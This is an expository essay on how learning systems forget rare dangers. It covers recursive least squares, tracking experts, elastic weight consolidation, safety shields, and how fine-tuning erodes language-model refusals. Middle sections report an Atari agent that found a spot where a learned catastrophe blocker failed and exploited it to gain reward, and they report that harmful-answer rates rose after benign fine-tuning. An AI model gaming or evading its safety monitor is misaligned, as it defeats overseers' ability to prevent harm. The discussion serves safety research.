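The rule that best protects the robot in the unchanged town also makes it slowest to recognise the dam in the other. The two middle rows are compromises. Shin and Lee (2020) proposed the one with a minimum in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*. They discount every direction equally but add a small amount of information δ (0.1 in the row above) to each at every step, so the total in each direction never falls below δ/(1 − λ). They argue that directional methods generally converge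 more slowly, and that theirs keeps exponential convergence when the data are persistently exciting. However, the added information doesn't come from evidence, so the information about an option the robot has crossed 100 times can eventually fall to the same minimum as for one it has never tried.

The other compromise follows Lai and Bernstein's suggestion to apply a separate forgetting or resetting rule to the directions without data. A designer could base the rule's speed on how long such dangers usually last.

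The designer can also make the controller keep probing. This is often acceptable for a machine, where a small extra vibration may be enough, and researchers have recently tried to reduce the disturbance. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) studies probing signals that fade over time while the estimates still converge. Lai, Panagou and Bernstein (2025) change the estimator instead in *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation*. Ordinary recursive least squares includes a pull towards the starting estimate, and they proved that if this pull fades to zero, the estimates can converge to the true values without continued excitation. Both approaches help a controller learn parameters that stay fixed, but if a dam goes up after the probing has faded, the controller has no new data that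 would reveal it.

The robot also can't safely stop probing just because its predictions are accurate, since prediction errors can vanish while some parameters are still wrong. Persistent excitation requires information about every direction, but the robot can get that information without taking every action. A depth gauge at the bridge would provide enough information about the floods. With the gauge's readings in the regressor, directional forgetting would discount the old evidence about the floods as new evidence replaced it, and the robot could learn about the dam without entering the river.

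## Remembering values for conditions that return

Directional forgetting keeps the ford's value while no evidence about the ford arrives. A different problem occurs when new evidence correctly contradicts an old value, but only for a time. Suppose the ford is worth −9.1 in the storm season, when the river floods on one day in ten, and +1 in the dry season, when it never floods. A robot with a depth gauge at the bridge gets evidence about the ford every day. After a few dry months, a typical forgetting rule will replace −9.1 with a value close to +1. The new value is right until the storms return, and then the robot has to relearn the old one.

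### Learning from expert advice

Theorists study these cases under the name "prediction with expert advice". An expert is any source of predictions, such as a forecaster, a formula or a fixed rule. In each round, the learner receives predictions from N experts and combines them into its own. The outcome then shows how well every expert did, including those the learner ignored. The robot's experts might be 1,000 rules for predicting floods from the date and the rainfall. The gauge lets the robot score all of them daily, whichever route it takes.

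Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator, an imaginary forecaster who knows in advance which expert to follow and when to switch. Koolen and van Erven (2010) recount in *Freezing and Sleeping* that the computer scientist Yoav Freund asked in 2000 how well an efficient learner could do against a comparator that uses only a few of the experts. This comparator switches k times among m of the N experts, with m much smaller than k, so most of its switches are returns to an expert it has used before. For example, if a different expert is best in each of two alternating seasons, m stays at 2 however many years pass.

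The learner keeps a weight for each expert. After each outcome it applies the loss update

weight ← weight × e^(−η × loss)

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η determines how strongly each loss counts. Suppose one expert suits the storm season and another the dry season, and whichever is out of season loses 0.5 more per day. With η = 1, a dry season of 100 days multiplies the storm expert's weight, relative to the other's, by e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22. The storm expert then needs 100 stormy days to make up the difference. A plain average of old rewards causes the same kind of delay.

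### From Fixed Share to mixing past posteriors

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, shortened the delay with a method called Fixed Share. After the loss update, the learner takes a small fraction β of the total weight and divides it equally:

new weight = (1 − β) × updated weight + β / N

With β = 0.01 and 1,000 experts, every expert receives a weight of at least 0.00001 each day, however badly it has done, so the storm expert overtakes the dry-season expert after about 20 stormy days instead of 100. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, compare this step to a weak restart, because it mixes a little of the learner's initial belief into its current one. However, the storm expert gets no credit for predicting past storms, and starts from the same minimum as hundreds of experts that have never been right.

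Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, changed where the shared weight goes. The weights after a loss update are called a posterior, and their learner works as follows:

1. Apply the loss update to get today's posterior.
2. Average the starting weights and the posteriors from all earlier days.
3. Set tomorrow's weights to (1 − β) × today's posterior + β × that average.

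If the storm expert held nearly all the weight on a third of past days, its average weight is about 1/3, so it now receives 0.0033 in weight a day, 333 times what Fixed Share gives it. Weights grow exponentially once an expert starts doing well, so the storm expert takes the lead after about nine days, about 12 days sooner than under Fixed Share.

This memory also fades slowly. An expert that led for 100 days and was then wrong for 9,900 still has an average weight of about 1/100, and its recovery takes only about a week longer than the storm expert's. Ordinary discounting with λ = 0.99 would have multiplied the old evidence by about 10^−43 over the same period. The plain average requires storing only two numbers per expert. Bousquet and Warmuth proved a better guarantee for a version that gives recent posteriors more of the shared weight, but the two versions performed about equally well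 in their experiments.

Those experiments used 20,000 simulated experts. In the first, three of them took turns being the best, for 200 rounds each. A learner with only the loss update got stuck on the first good expert. Fixed Share took about as long to recover after every switch, whereas mixing past posteriors recovered faster whenever an earlier expert returned. In a longer test with ten good experts, 1,800 rounds passed between each expert's turns, and the memory still helped. It slightly worsened performance during the first cycle, when no earlier expert had returned yet.

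### What remembering saves

A learner that doesn't know the comparator's choices has to pay for this in extra loss. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, derive the amount by counting the possible comparators and taking the logarithm. For the logarithmic loss, and with m much smaller than k, the regret that no learner can avoid in the worst case is of order

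m log(N/m) + k log m + k log(T/k)

where T is the number of rounds. The terms have separate meanings:

- m log(N/m) is the cost of finding out which m experts matter, which the learner pays once.
- k log m is the cost of choosing among those m experts at each switch.
- k log(T/k) is the cost of finding out when the switches happen.

With N = 1,000 experts, m = 3 and k = 50 switches, identifying the three experts adds 3 × ln(333) = 17 and choosing among them adds 50 × ln 3 = 55, for a total of 72. A learner that starts afresh at each switch has to pick from all 1,000 experts every time, so its total is 50 × ln 1,000 = 345. In this accounting, locating the switches adds the same amount to both totals, about 265 if T is 10,000.

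Freund knew of a method that comes close to this ideal, but it runs a separate learner for every possible group of m experts. With N = 1,000 and m = 3, it needs 166 million learners. Bousquet and Warmuth's method is fast, but their guarantee includes twice the extra loss from locating the switches. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, proved that a fast method needs to count this loss a second time only for switches back to an old expert.

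The table shows the results of the published formulas for the same example with T = 10,000. Each method is tuned to k, m and T, which a real learner wouldn't know.

| Method | Limit on regret, N = 1,000 | Limit on regret, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with one learner per group | 367 | 387 |
| Fixed Share | 667 | 1,019 |
| Bousquet and Warmuth | 751 | 772 |
| Robinson and Herbster | 673 | 694 |

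With 1,000 experts, the second term for locating switches cancels the entire reduction from memory. Robinson and Herbster's upper limit is lower than Fixed Share's only with more than about 1,100 experts. A method can do much better in practice than these limits, but they suggest that memory is most useful when the right expert is hard to find.

Robinson and Herbster's method also forgets, because it replaces the plain average of past posteriors with a discounted one. In this example, the guarantee is best with a forgetting factor of about 0.9976, which leaves an expert that has not done well for 5,000 rounds with only 0.0006% of its remembered weight. Under a plain average, an expert that stopped doing well at round 5,000 would still have half of its remembered weight at round 10,000. The discounted setting suits conditions that return often, but it gives almost no benefit when a regime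 returns only once in 5,000 rounds.

Remembering which expert was good isn't enough if the expert has changed in the meantime. Koolen and van Erven consider an expert that estimates the frequency of ones while the data consist of a block of ones, a block of zeros and another block of ones. If each block has 100 entries, the expert predicts a one with probability 0.99 after the first block, 0.5 after the second and only 0.67 after the third. They solve this by showing the expert only the data from its own regime. A frozen expert resumes where it stopped, while a sleeping expert also accounts for the time that has passed. The robot could freeze its estimate of the storm-season flood rate each spring, but its estimate of how far the river has eroded the bank should account for the time between storm seasons.

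### Seeing only the chosen option

Bandit learners, which see only the results of their own choices, lose most of the benefit of memory. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, used a single design to compare them with learners that see the results of every option. A main algorithm holds a weight for each option, and each option also has a small algorithm that learns how much confidence to place in it currently. When an option stops doing well, its small algorithm lowers that confidence. The main algorithm then hardly changes the option's weight, which is still there when conditions return.

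With full information, this design has a regret bound of order √(T(k log T + m log N)). Standard methods without memory have k log N in place of m log N. Extending the approach to bandits multiplies everything under the root by N. For the example above with T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the bandit bounds are about 70,000 with memory and 91,000 without. Neither is a useful guarantee, because losses lie between −1 and 1 and regret therefore can't exceed 20,000.

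Zheng and colleagues therefore looked at an easier case, in which only a few options have a nonzero loss in any round. When the best option never changes, this sparsity greatly reduces the regret that comes from having many options. They proved that sparsity doesn't help in general when the best option switches. For any bandit algorithm, there are losses with at most two nonzero entries per round that cause regret of at least order √(TNk). The proof leads the algorithm to concentrate on one good option and then makes another option better while the algorithm isn't trying it, which is the same problem the robot has in the town with the dam.

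They also found a case in which memory does help. If losses are sparse and the comparator keeps returning to a small, fixed number of options, their algorithm has regret of order

k^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + N³ log T

For some combinations of many options and frequent switches, the new limit grows more slowly than T while the standard limit does not. In the paper's example, N grows like T^0.3 and k like T^0.7, and the new limit is of order T^0.9 × log T. Ignoring constants, this limit drops below T only after about 3 × 10^15 rounds. The result shows that memory can help a bandit learner in principle, but it is of little use for a robot that crosses a river once a day.

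### Limits on efficient memory

Many learners adjust continuous quantities, such as the weights of a model, instead of choosing from a list. Assos and colleagues study this problem with d adjustable numbers and a comparator that switches k times among m settings of those numbers. One could place a fine grid over all possible settings, treat each grid point as an expert, and apply Bousquet and Warmuth's method. For a common class of losses called exp-concave, which includes squared error on a bounded range, the regret would be of order md + k, ignoring logarithms. The difficulty is the size of the grid, which could need about 10^430 points with d = 100 and T = 10,000.

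Known fast methods relearn the setting after every switch and have regret of order dk. For m = 2, d = 100 and k = 50, this is 5,000 instead of 250. A better fast algorithm probably can't close the whole gap. Assos and colleagues show that if a conjecture about hidden patterns in random networks is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee regret much below k√d, or 500 in this example, even when the comparator only alternates between two settings. Their proof turns a network into a series of losses on which a learner can make a clear gain only if the network contains a hidden, fully connected group. A fast learner with low enough regret could detect such groups, which is impossible if the conjecture is true.

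The conjecture is unproven, and the best a fast method can achieve could be anywhere between k√d and dk. The barrier also depends on the loss. With strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, relearning is easy enough that fast methods achieve the best possible dependence on k without any memory.

The learner in these results has to work out when a switch happens and which regime has returned. If a reliable signal identified the current regime, the learner could keep separate estimates for each regime and update only the matching ones. Its regret would be of order md. Zheng and colleagues make a similar comparison for experts. A learner that knows when the switches happen but not which regimes match has regret of order √(Tk log N), while one that also knows which regimes match has regret of order √(Tm log N). With k = 50 and m = 3, the second figure is about a quarter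 of the first.

### Recognising a return

Learners without such a memory do badly when old conditions return. In *Lifelong Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2020) simulated 10,000 bandit problems in a row, each with ten options and 1,000 rounds. For each problem, a top-level learner chose one of 21 settings for how much a UCB method should explore. Most options were poor in the first third of the problems, good in the middle third and poor again in the last.

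Windowed and discounted versions of the top-level learner adapted to the first change, but a plain average did not. When the original conditions returned, both adaptive versions took a long time to find the setting they had used before. The window of 1,000 problems no longer contained anything from the first third, and discounting at 0.9975 per problem had cut the weight of the last results from that third to about 0.02%. The plain average was competitive overall, even though it had never adapted.

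Other designs store what they learned in each regime for later reuse. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes one that saves its beliefs for each regime, monitors its prediction errors for signs of a switch, and reloads the saved beliefs when a known regime returns. In simulations with three recurring regimes over 2,000 rounds, it had 59.0% less regret than the best competing method.

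Nassar and colleagues built an agent that stores old data instead of old beliefs. When a new batch of data arrives, the agent searches its memory for the earlier batches that best help to predict it, and ignores the rest. They tested it on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole while gravity changes. The agent learned from scratch at each new gravity, but when an earlier gravity returned, it used data from one trial to find the relevant memories and quickly regained its performance. It also recovered quickly when it wasn't told that gravity had changed.

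Both designs need some experience of the returning conditions before they can retrieve anything. A failed swing does no harm in a simulation, so an agent can safely use one trial to detect those conditions.

### Rare dangers

At the ford, a flood may serve as that trial. Suppose the robot has no gauge and uses the ford throughout the dry season. When the storms return, it loses 91 on average up to and including the first flood. If its memory then restores the value of −9.1 at once, the losses end there. A robot that needed three floods to relearn the value would lose 273, so memory saves 182 units a season. But memory can't help the robot avoid the first flood unless a calendar, a forecast or a gauge signals that the storm season has begun. The robot also needs such a signal to learn that the storms are over.

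A loss of 91 may be acceptable if the agent earns 300 units from the ford in the dry months. If each storm-season crossing lost 1,000 on average, the loss would be 10,000, and a quick recovery afterwards would do little to offset it.

The robot must also have learned the danger well enough to recall it. Bousquet and Warmuth tested this with two experts that took turns predicting well, the first for 200 rounds at a time and the second for 50. Fixed Share never switched to the second expert in time and did worse than a learner that ignored that expert. Mixing past posteriors also failed at first, but each short stretch slightly increased the second expert's remembered weight, and after five of them the learner could switch in time. This gradual build-up works for a mild hazard that returns every year, but a danger that lasts a few days and returns once a decade might do damage several times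 before the memory helped.

Regret is a poor measure for this purpose because it adds up losses over all rounds. For squared error with losses between 0 and 1, the limits in the table are halved, so Robinson and Herbster's limit with 1,000 experts is about 337 over 50 switches. This allows regret equal to nearly seven worst possible losses per switch, and even the ideal method's limit allows almost four.

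A learner could ignore a rare danger completely and stay within the guarantee. Suppose the danger appears twice in 10,000 rounds, for five rounds each time. Ignoring it adds at most ten units of loss. A comparator that responds to the danger needs four extra switches, two to the right expert and two back, and these raise the limit on regret by about 23. A useful guarantee here would have to limit the damage each time the danger returns, or count a catastrophe as far more than one bad round.

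## Protecting values by what is at stake

Regret guarantees allow a learner to ignore a rare danger. Many methods for preserving old knowledge have a similar weakness because they protect a value according to how often the agent uses it. The alternative is to protect a value according to its stakes, the size of the loss if it is missing when the agent needs it.

### Frequency and stakes

Suppose the delivery robot takes a certain turning every day and meets ice on the bridge once in five years. A method that protects values in proportion to how often they are used would protect the turning about 1,800 times as much as the habit of slowing down on ice. But if a wrong turning loses 1 unit and a skid loses 10,000, forgetting the turning would lose 1 unit a day, and forgetting to slow down on ice would lose about 5.5 on average. Frequency still matters, because the expected loss is the product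 of frequency and stakes.

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* gives a formula for people who can consider only a few possible outcomes. In a limiting case, they should consider each outcome in proportion to

probability × distance of its payoff from the average payoff

For a flood at the ford, this product is 0.1 × 90.9, and for a dry crossing it is 0.9 × 10.1. Both equal 9.09, so floods get half of the attention although they occur on only a tenth of crossings. If the robot filled a ten-crossing memory this way, the memory would have a 0.1% chance of containing no floods, compared with 35% if floods were stored only as often as they occur. The robot would also have to record that floods are over-represented, or it would value the ford at −49.5.

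*Exploring replay* explains a similar product in the neuroscientists Mattar and Daw's theory of which experiences an animal should replay. They multiply need (how often the animal expects to be in a state) by gain (how much the replay would improve its choices there). This rule suits planning better than preserving values. While the robot still values the ford at −9.1, replaying a flood doesn't change its choice of route, so the gain is about zero until the value has drifted almost far enough to cause an accident. According to *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, Mattar and Daw's model includes a small minimum gain for technical reasons. Such a minimum would also keep the floods in replay.

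### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a popular method of protecting a network's earlier learning, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). At the end of a task, EWC stores every weight along with a measure of its importance to that task. Later training then minimises

loss on the new task + (κ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

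where θᵢ is the current weight, θᵢ* its stored value, Fᵢ its importance and κ the overall strength of the penalty. The effect is like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

In a series of digit-recognition tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to every weight equally. This reduced forgetting, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned both tasks. When agents played ten Atari games in turn, ordinary DQNs never mastered more than one game at a time. Agents with EWC learned several, but their total score was lower than that of ten separate networks.

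The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition, which in words is

Fᵢ = average of (slope of log p(output | input) as θᵢ changes)²

The average is over inputs from the old task and outputs drawn from the network's own predictions. For an agent, these are states and actions. Coursey and colleagues estimated this average for their simulated robots from the final episode before each change of task, so it reflected whatever the agent was doing in that episode.

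Fisher information plays the same role in EWC as the information matrix R does in recursive least squares, but EWC keeps only one number per weight and discards the information about combinations of weights. In the two-weight model, both weights are −4.55 and equally important after training on the ford. If the springs pull as hard as the new data, training on dry shortcuts worth +5 raises the shortcut weight only to 0.2 and doesn't change the water weight. The ford's estimate becomes −4.3, so the robot still avoids the ford, but it values a dry shortcut at 0.2 instead of +5. Recursive least squares, which keeps the information about combinations, got both values right.

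Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to a trained Atari agent's weights, only in directions that had no effect on the agent's output according to the Fisher information. The agent's score still fell. They concluded that their method underestimated the importance of some weights.

### Why rare situations get little protection

Suppose a weight affects the agent's behavior in only one kind of situation, which makes up a fraction p of the sample. In all other situations the slope is zero. If the average squared slope in the relevant situations is G, then

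Fᵢ = p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G

A weight that matters in one case in 1,000 therefore gets a thousandth of the protection of an equally influential weight that always matters. If later training pulls on a weight with a steady force g, the weight moves a distance of g / (κ × p × G) before the spring balances the pull, so the same force moves the rarely used weight 1,000 times as far.

This is reasonable if all errors are equally harmful, because errors in the rare situation then contribute only a thousandth as much to the average loss. If an error there does 1,000 times as much harm, the designer can multiply each squared slope by the stakes of its situation before averaging. With stakes of 1,000 for the rare situation and 1 for the rest, both weights get about the same protection.

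Taking stakes into account can't protect a value if the sample used to compute the Fisher information contains no situation where that value applies. On a series of image-recognition tasks, van de Ven found that computing the Fisher information from 500 random examples gave a final accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 84.9% using all the examples and 69.5% without EWC. But these tasks had no rare classes. A random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing a situation that makes up one case in 1,000, and the weights used only in that situation would then get no protection, however high the stakes. An episode of Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm task also has 500 steps, but because neighboring steps resemble each other, one episode is even more likely than a random sample of that size to miss a rare situation.

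Successful avoidance weakens the protection further. The robot passes the turn-off to the ford every day, so the sample includes that state. If its network gives each route a score and converts the scores into probabilities, the Fisher information of the ford's score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing the ford. This is 0.25 for an undecided robot but only 0.001 for one that would choose the ford once in 1,000 days. At that point, a small change in the score has little effect, but the penalty underestimates the effect of a large one. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.5 changes the policy about 29 times as much as the penalty implies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the penalty approximates.

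The designer can choose a better sample than the agent's recent behavior. *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a robot that learned to move considerately among people and then to brake before collisions. To preserve the first skill, its designers computed the Fisher information over a selected set of safe camera frames. Recordings of floods could be used the same way for the ford.

Even with a suitable sample, EWC may not protect a value well enough. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used EWC to preserve a language model's refusals of harmful requests, which its safety training had covered in thousands of examples. After further training on maths problems, harmful requests succeeded 66.0% of the time without EWC and 44.8% with it. Replaying stored safety examples cut the figure to 0.5%.

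### Robots with safety limits

Coursey and colleagues tested EWC on the arm that works near a coffee mug and on two simulated running robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The runners had to cover as much ground as possible without exceeding a speed limit, and every step above the limit had a cost of 1. After each million steps, a robot lost some of its legs or got them back, so it needed a new way of running. The speed limit stayed the same. The study compared eight algorithms, including these five:

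- PPO, which ignores both the safety limit and earlier tasks.
- CPO, which tries to keep the expected cost below a limit.
- PPO+EWC, which adds the EWC penalty to PPO.
- Safe EWC, which is PPO+EWC with five times the cost subtracted from the reward.
- CF-EWC, which is PPO+EWC with each sample weighted by 1/(cost + 1) in the Fisher information.

The table shows averages over all tasks and five random seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, as a share of the reward gained through training. For the arm, it is based on success rate instead of reward.

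| Robot and measure | PPO | CPO | PPO+EWC | Safe EWC | CF-EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: reward | 2,079 | 1,536 | 2,037 | 1,631 | 2,067 |
| Cheetah: forgetting | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.242 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
| Cheetah: cost | 7,368 | 496 | 6,423 | 393 | 6,294 |
| Ant: reward | 3,282 | 2,709 | 3,645 | 2,690 | 3,740 |
| Ant: forgetting | 0.022 | 0.303 | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| Ant: cost | 9,181 | 886 | 11,062 | 312 | 11,209 |
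| Arm: success | 89% | 85% | 88% | 14% | 79% |
| Arm: forgetting | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.366 | 0.070 | 0.510 |
| Arm: cost | 112,210 | 68,818 | 130,253 | 25,014 | 126,259 |

EWC alone improved safety little or not at all. Safe EWC had the lowest cost of the five algorithms on every robot, but on the runners it earned 20% to 26% less reward than PPO+EWC. Its cost was clearly lower than CPO's on the ant, but the difference on the cheetah was well within the noise. On the arm, costs varied so much that the standard deviation for PPO was more than twice the mean.

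Safe EWC performed poorly at the arm's actual tasks, succeeding with 39% of the buttons, 3% of the faucets and none of the drawers. Its low forgetting score of 0.070 means little, because an agent that has hardly learned a task has little to forget. The factor of 5 may be part of the problem. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier paper on the running robots, explains that the factor came from dividing the highest reward by the highest cost. This put the two on a similar scale for the runners, but it doesn't measure the harm done by a spilled mug.

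The experiments also don't show whether EWC helped the agents remember the limits. Coursey and colleagues did not test PPO with the cost penalty but without EWC, so the penalty alone may explain the lower costs.

CF-EWC weights samples by cost, but it gives costly samples less protection so that the network can more easily unlearn unsafe behavior. A sample with a cost of 9 counts a tenth as much as one with no cost. Cost also differs from stakes, because it measures harm that occurred, while the stakes of a safety value depend on the harm it prevents. A robot that stops in front of a flooded river has a cost of 0, so CF-EWC gives that moment the same weight as a cost-free moment on a dry road. Weighting it by stakes would require an estimate of what would have happened if the robot had driven on.

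This study measures forgetting as lost reward or success, not lost safety. A cheetah that forgot its speed limit would probably run faster and earn more reward, so it might appear to have forgotten nothing. The agents also encountered the constraints constantly, since the speed limit applied at every step and the mug always stood between the arm and its target. The results therefore don't show whether agents would forget a constraint that matters once in a million steps. A better test would remove the mug for several million steps, put it back, and count the spills in the first few episodes.

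### Should safety values be exempt from forgetting?

If the stakes are high enough, a designer might exempt a value from forgetting altogether. This makes sense if the value will stay valid, if its loss can't be easily repaired, and if the designer can tell which values qualify.

Even the first condition can fail. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an Atari agent for about four and a half hours and block its catastrophic moves. A second network, the blocker, learned from these decisions and then took over from the person. In the game Road Runner, an early blocker was unreliable. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels and retrained it, which cut the agent's death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. If they had made the first blocker permanent, they would have preserved those mistakes too.

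Whether a value stays valid depends partly on how the designer states it. The rule "never use the ford" becomes outdated when a dam goes up, while "never enter water deeper than 20 cm" remains valid and lets the robot use the ford when it is dry. The more general rule is the better candidate for an exemption, but the robot needs a way to measure the depth.

A lost value can be restored with little training if someone notices the loss in time and still has the right examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a recovery step for language models that uses 50 safety examples after 5,000 examples of ordinary training. This step would probably come too late for the robot on the icy bridge. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest when nobody can safely test for the value before it is needed.

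The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. The designer can list floods and weight limits, but not every useful habit the agent has learned by itself. Learned definitions of danger also have gaps. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more easily. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the early blocker failed to detect the danger. Exempting everything that might matter would not work either, because it would resemble the springs of equal stiffness, which prevented the network from learning its second task.

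### Three ways to exempt a value

One option is shielding, which puts a fixed constraint outside the learner. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a monitor that overrides an agent's action only if the action would lead to a violation of a formal rule. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is also separate from the learning rule, so training cannot overwrite it through interference.

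An agent whose catastrophic actions are blocked can still forget to avoid them. In the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues' blocker prevented every catastrophe, but the agent kept attempting them. When it always chose its most probable move, it made 0.079 attempts per episode while it was still learning and none once the researchers turned learning off. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so it would have been a mistake to remove the blocker because the agent had behaved well for a while.

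A blocker that learns from a person is also expensive to build for rare dangers. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe in every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only one observation in about 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting as many examples would have taken 110 days. The blocker is therefore much easier to build while the agent still makes mistakes.

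Designers can instead compute a shield from a model of the environment. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground near lava. Without a shield, it earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents fell in only a few times. This protection depends on the model's accuracy, and *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing methods for assuming that the model is fixed and correct. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps adapting to new data, and notes that this creates a tradeoff between safety and exploration. An adaptive shield can also bring back the original problem of forgetting, because it gets little new evidence about a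 danger it keeps the agent away from.

A second option is to reserve places in memory, as Lipton and colleagues did with their danger buffer. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) also keeps safe and unsafe experiences in separate buffers and draws the unsafe ones more often than they occur. For the earlier agent that stored its whole history, reserving one of the 32 places in each batch would use only 3% of the training data and put a dangerous step in every batch, instead of in one batch in 3,125. A small reserve also avoids a problem Coursey and colleagues had with general replay, which ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

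Reserved memory covers only dangers the agent has already met and recorded. Rehearsal in simulated situations, the third option, can include floods that are deeper or faster than any the robot has seen. Rehearsals must be frequent enough to offset the forgetting between them. With the weight decay described earlier, the water weight falls from −14.1 to about −13.7 in 1,000 steps, which raises the ford's value only from −9.1 to −8.7.

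People may do something similar. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that after people saw the result of a choice, their brains more strongly replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. The researchers interpret this as a way of preserving memories. If so, the brain gives extra rehearsal to the knowledge it has used least, which is the knowledge EWC protects least.

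The robot should use rehearsal to maintain its behavior but calculate its confidence only from real observations, because simulated floods are not new evidence about the river. A simulator built before the dam will keep producing floods, and if the robot counts them as observations, it will become more and more certain of a danger that no longer exists.

### Retiring a value by review

All three options can lock in a mistaken or outdated value, such as a ban on the ford in the town with the dam. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* makes the same criticism of EWC and related methods, which reduce catastrophic forgetting but cannot discard outdated information.

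One reply is that such values should be removed only after someone reviews them, however long they have gone unused. The reviewer can use evidence that the robot doesn't have, such as a report of the dam, and can take the stakes into account, which a fixed window does not.

The best interval between reviews can be estimated. Suppose that inspecting the river costs r units and always gives the right answer. As before, b is the daily gain from using a safe ford and h is the daily chance that the danger ends. With a review every T days, the inspections cost r/T a day. If the danger ends, the robot avoids a safe ford for about T/2 days before anyone finds out, which adds an expected loss of about b × h × T/2 a day. The total is lowest when

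T = √(2r / (b × h))

With r = 10, b = 1 and h = 0.001, this is 141 days. The harm done by a flood doesn't affect the answer, because nobody has to enter the river to inspect it.

The best interval between inspections depends on how often inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear a dangerous ford 1% of the time, and the robot then uses it until the first flood. At the original stakes, each mistake loses 91 units and the best interval rises only to 148 days. If the expected loss per crossing is 1,000, each mistake loses 10,000 units and the best interval is 469 days. When the stakes are very high, making each inspection more reliable may therefore be more useful than inspecting more often.

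Reviews work only if someone carries them out, and reviewing a long list of exempt values takes a lot of attention. A missed review should probably trigger a warning and leave the value in place, since automatic deletion would bring back disuse forgetting. The learner also shouldn't make the final decision if it earns more reward without the constraint. In Road Runner, the agent in effect searched for weaknesses in the blocker.

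How hard it is to retire a value also depends on how it was protected. With a shield, the operator can delete one rule. With reserved memory or rehearsal, deleting the examples stops training from reinforcing the old avoidance, but the network's weights may still encode it, and the robot may keep taking the bridge until it has a reason to try the ford. Similarly, some patients keep their penicillin allergy label after a negative test.

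## Whether language models keep their safety training through later training

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a huge body of text and then on examples of good and bad answers, which give it safety dispositions, such as refusing to help with a crime or asking before deleting a user's files. Later, the developers or their customers often fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a narrower task such as solving maths problems or writing code.

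Training on the new task seldom tests any of these dispositions. A set of school maths problems contains no harmful requests, so training on it neither confirms nor contradicts the model's refusals. The robot's data stopped including floods because the robot avoided the ford, whereas the maths data lack harmful requests because whoever chose the data had no reason to include them.

Time alone does no damage, since a stored model stays the same until someone trains it. Weight decay can shrink idle weights during training, but usually too slowly to matter here. In the maths training described in the previous section, Alssum and colleagues used 5,000 problems, 3,000 steps, a step size of at most 0.00005 and a decay of 0.1. If the optimiser applies the decay separately from the gradient, an idle weight loses at most

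3,000 × 0.00005 × 0.1 = 1.5%

Yet the model then answered 66.0% of harmful requests. Nearly all of the lost refusals must be due to interference, because training on the maths problems changed weights that the refusals also depended on.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Alssum and colleagues trace the finding to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and others, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which showed that training on even harmless data can make a model's answers more harmful. Later studies mostly use the same kind of test, in which the model gets a few hundred harmful requests and a second model judges its answers. Below, the harmful-answer rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

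This rate depends heavily on the new task. Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, had a rate of 66.0% after learning maths, 46.4% after learning to write code, and 6.2% after learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

The damage a task does to safety training also depends on what the model has learned before it. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. On average, Mistral-7B's harmful-answer rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's rate after the science questions was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last.

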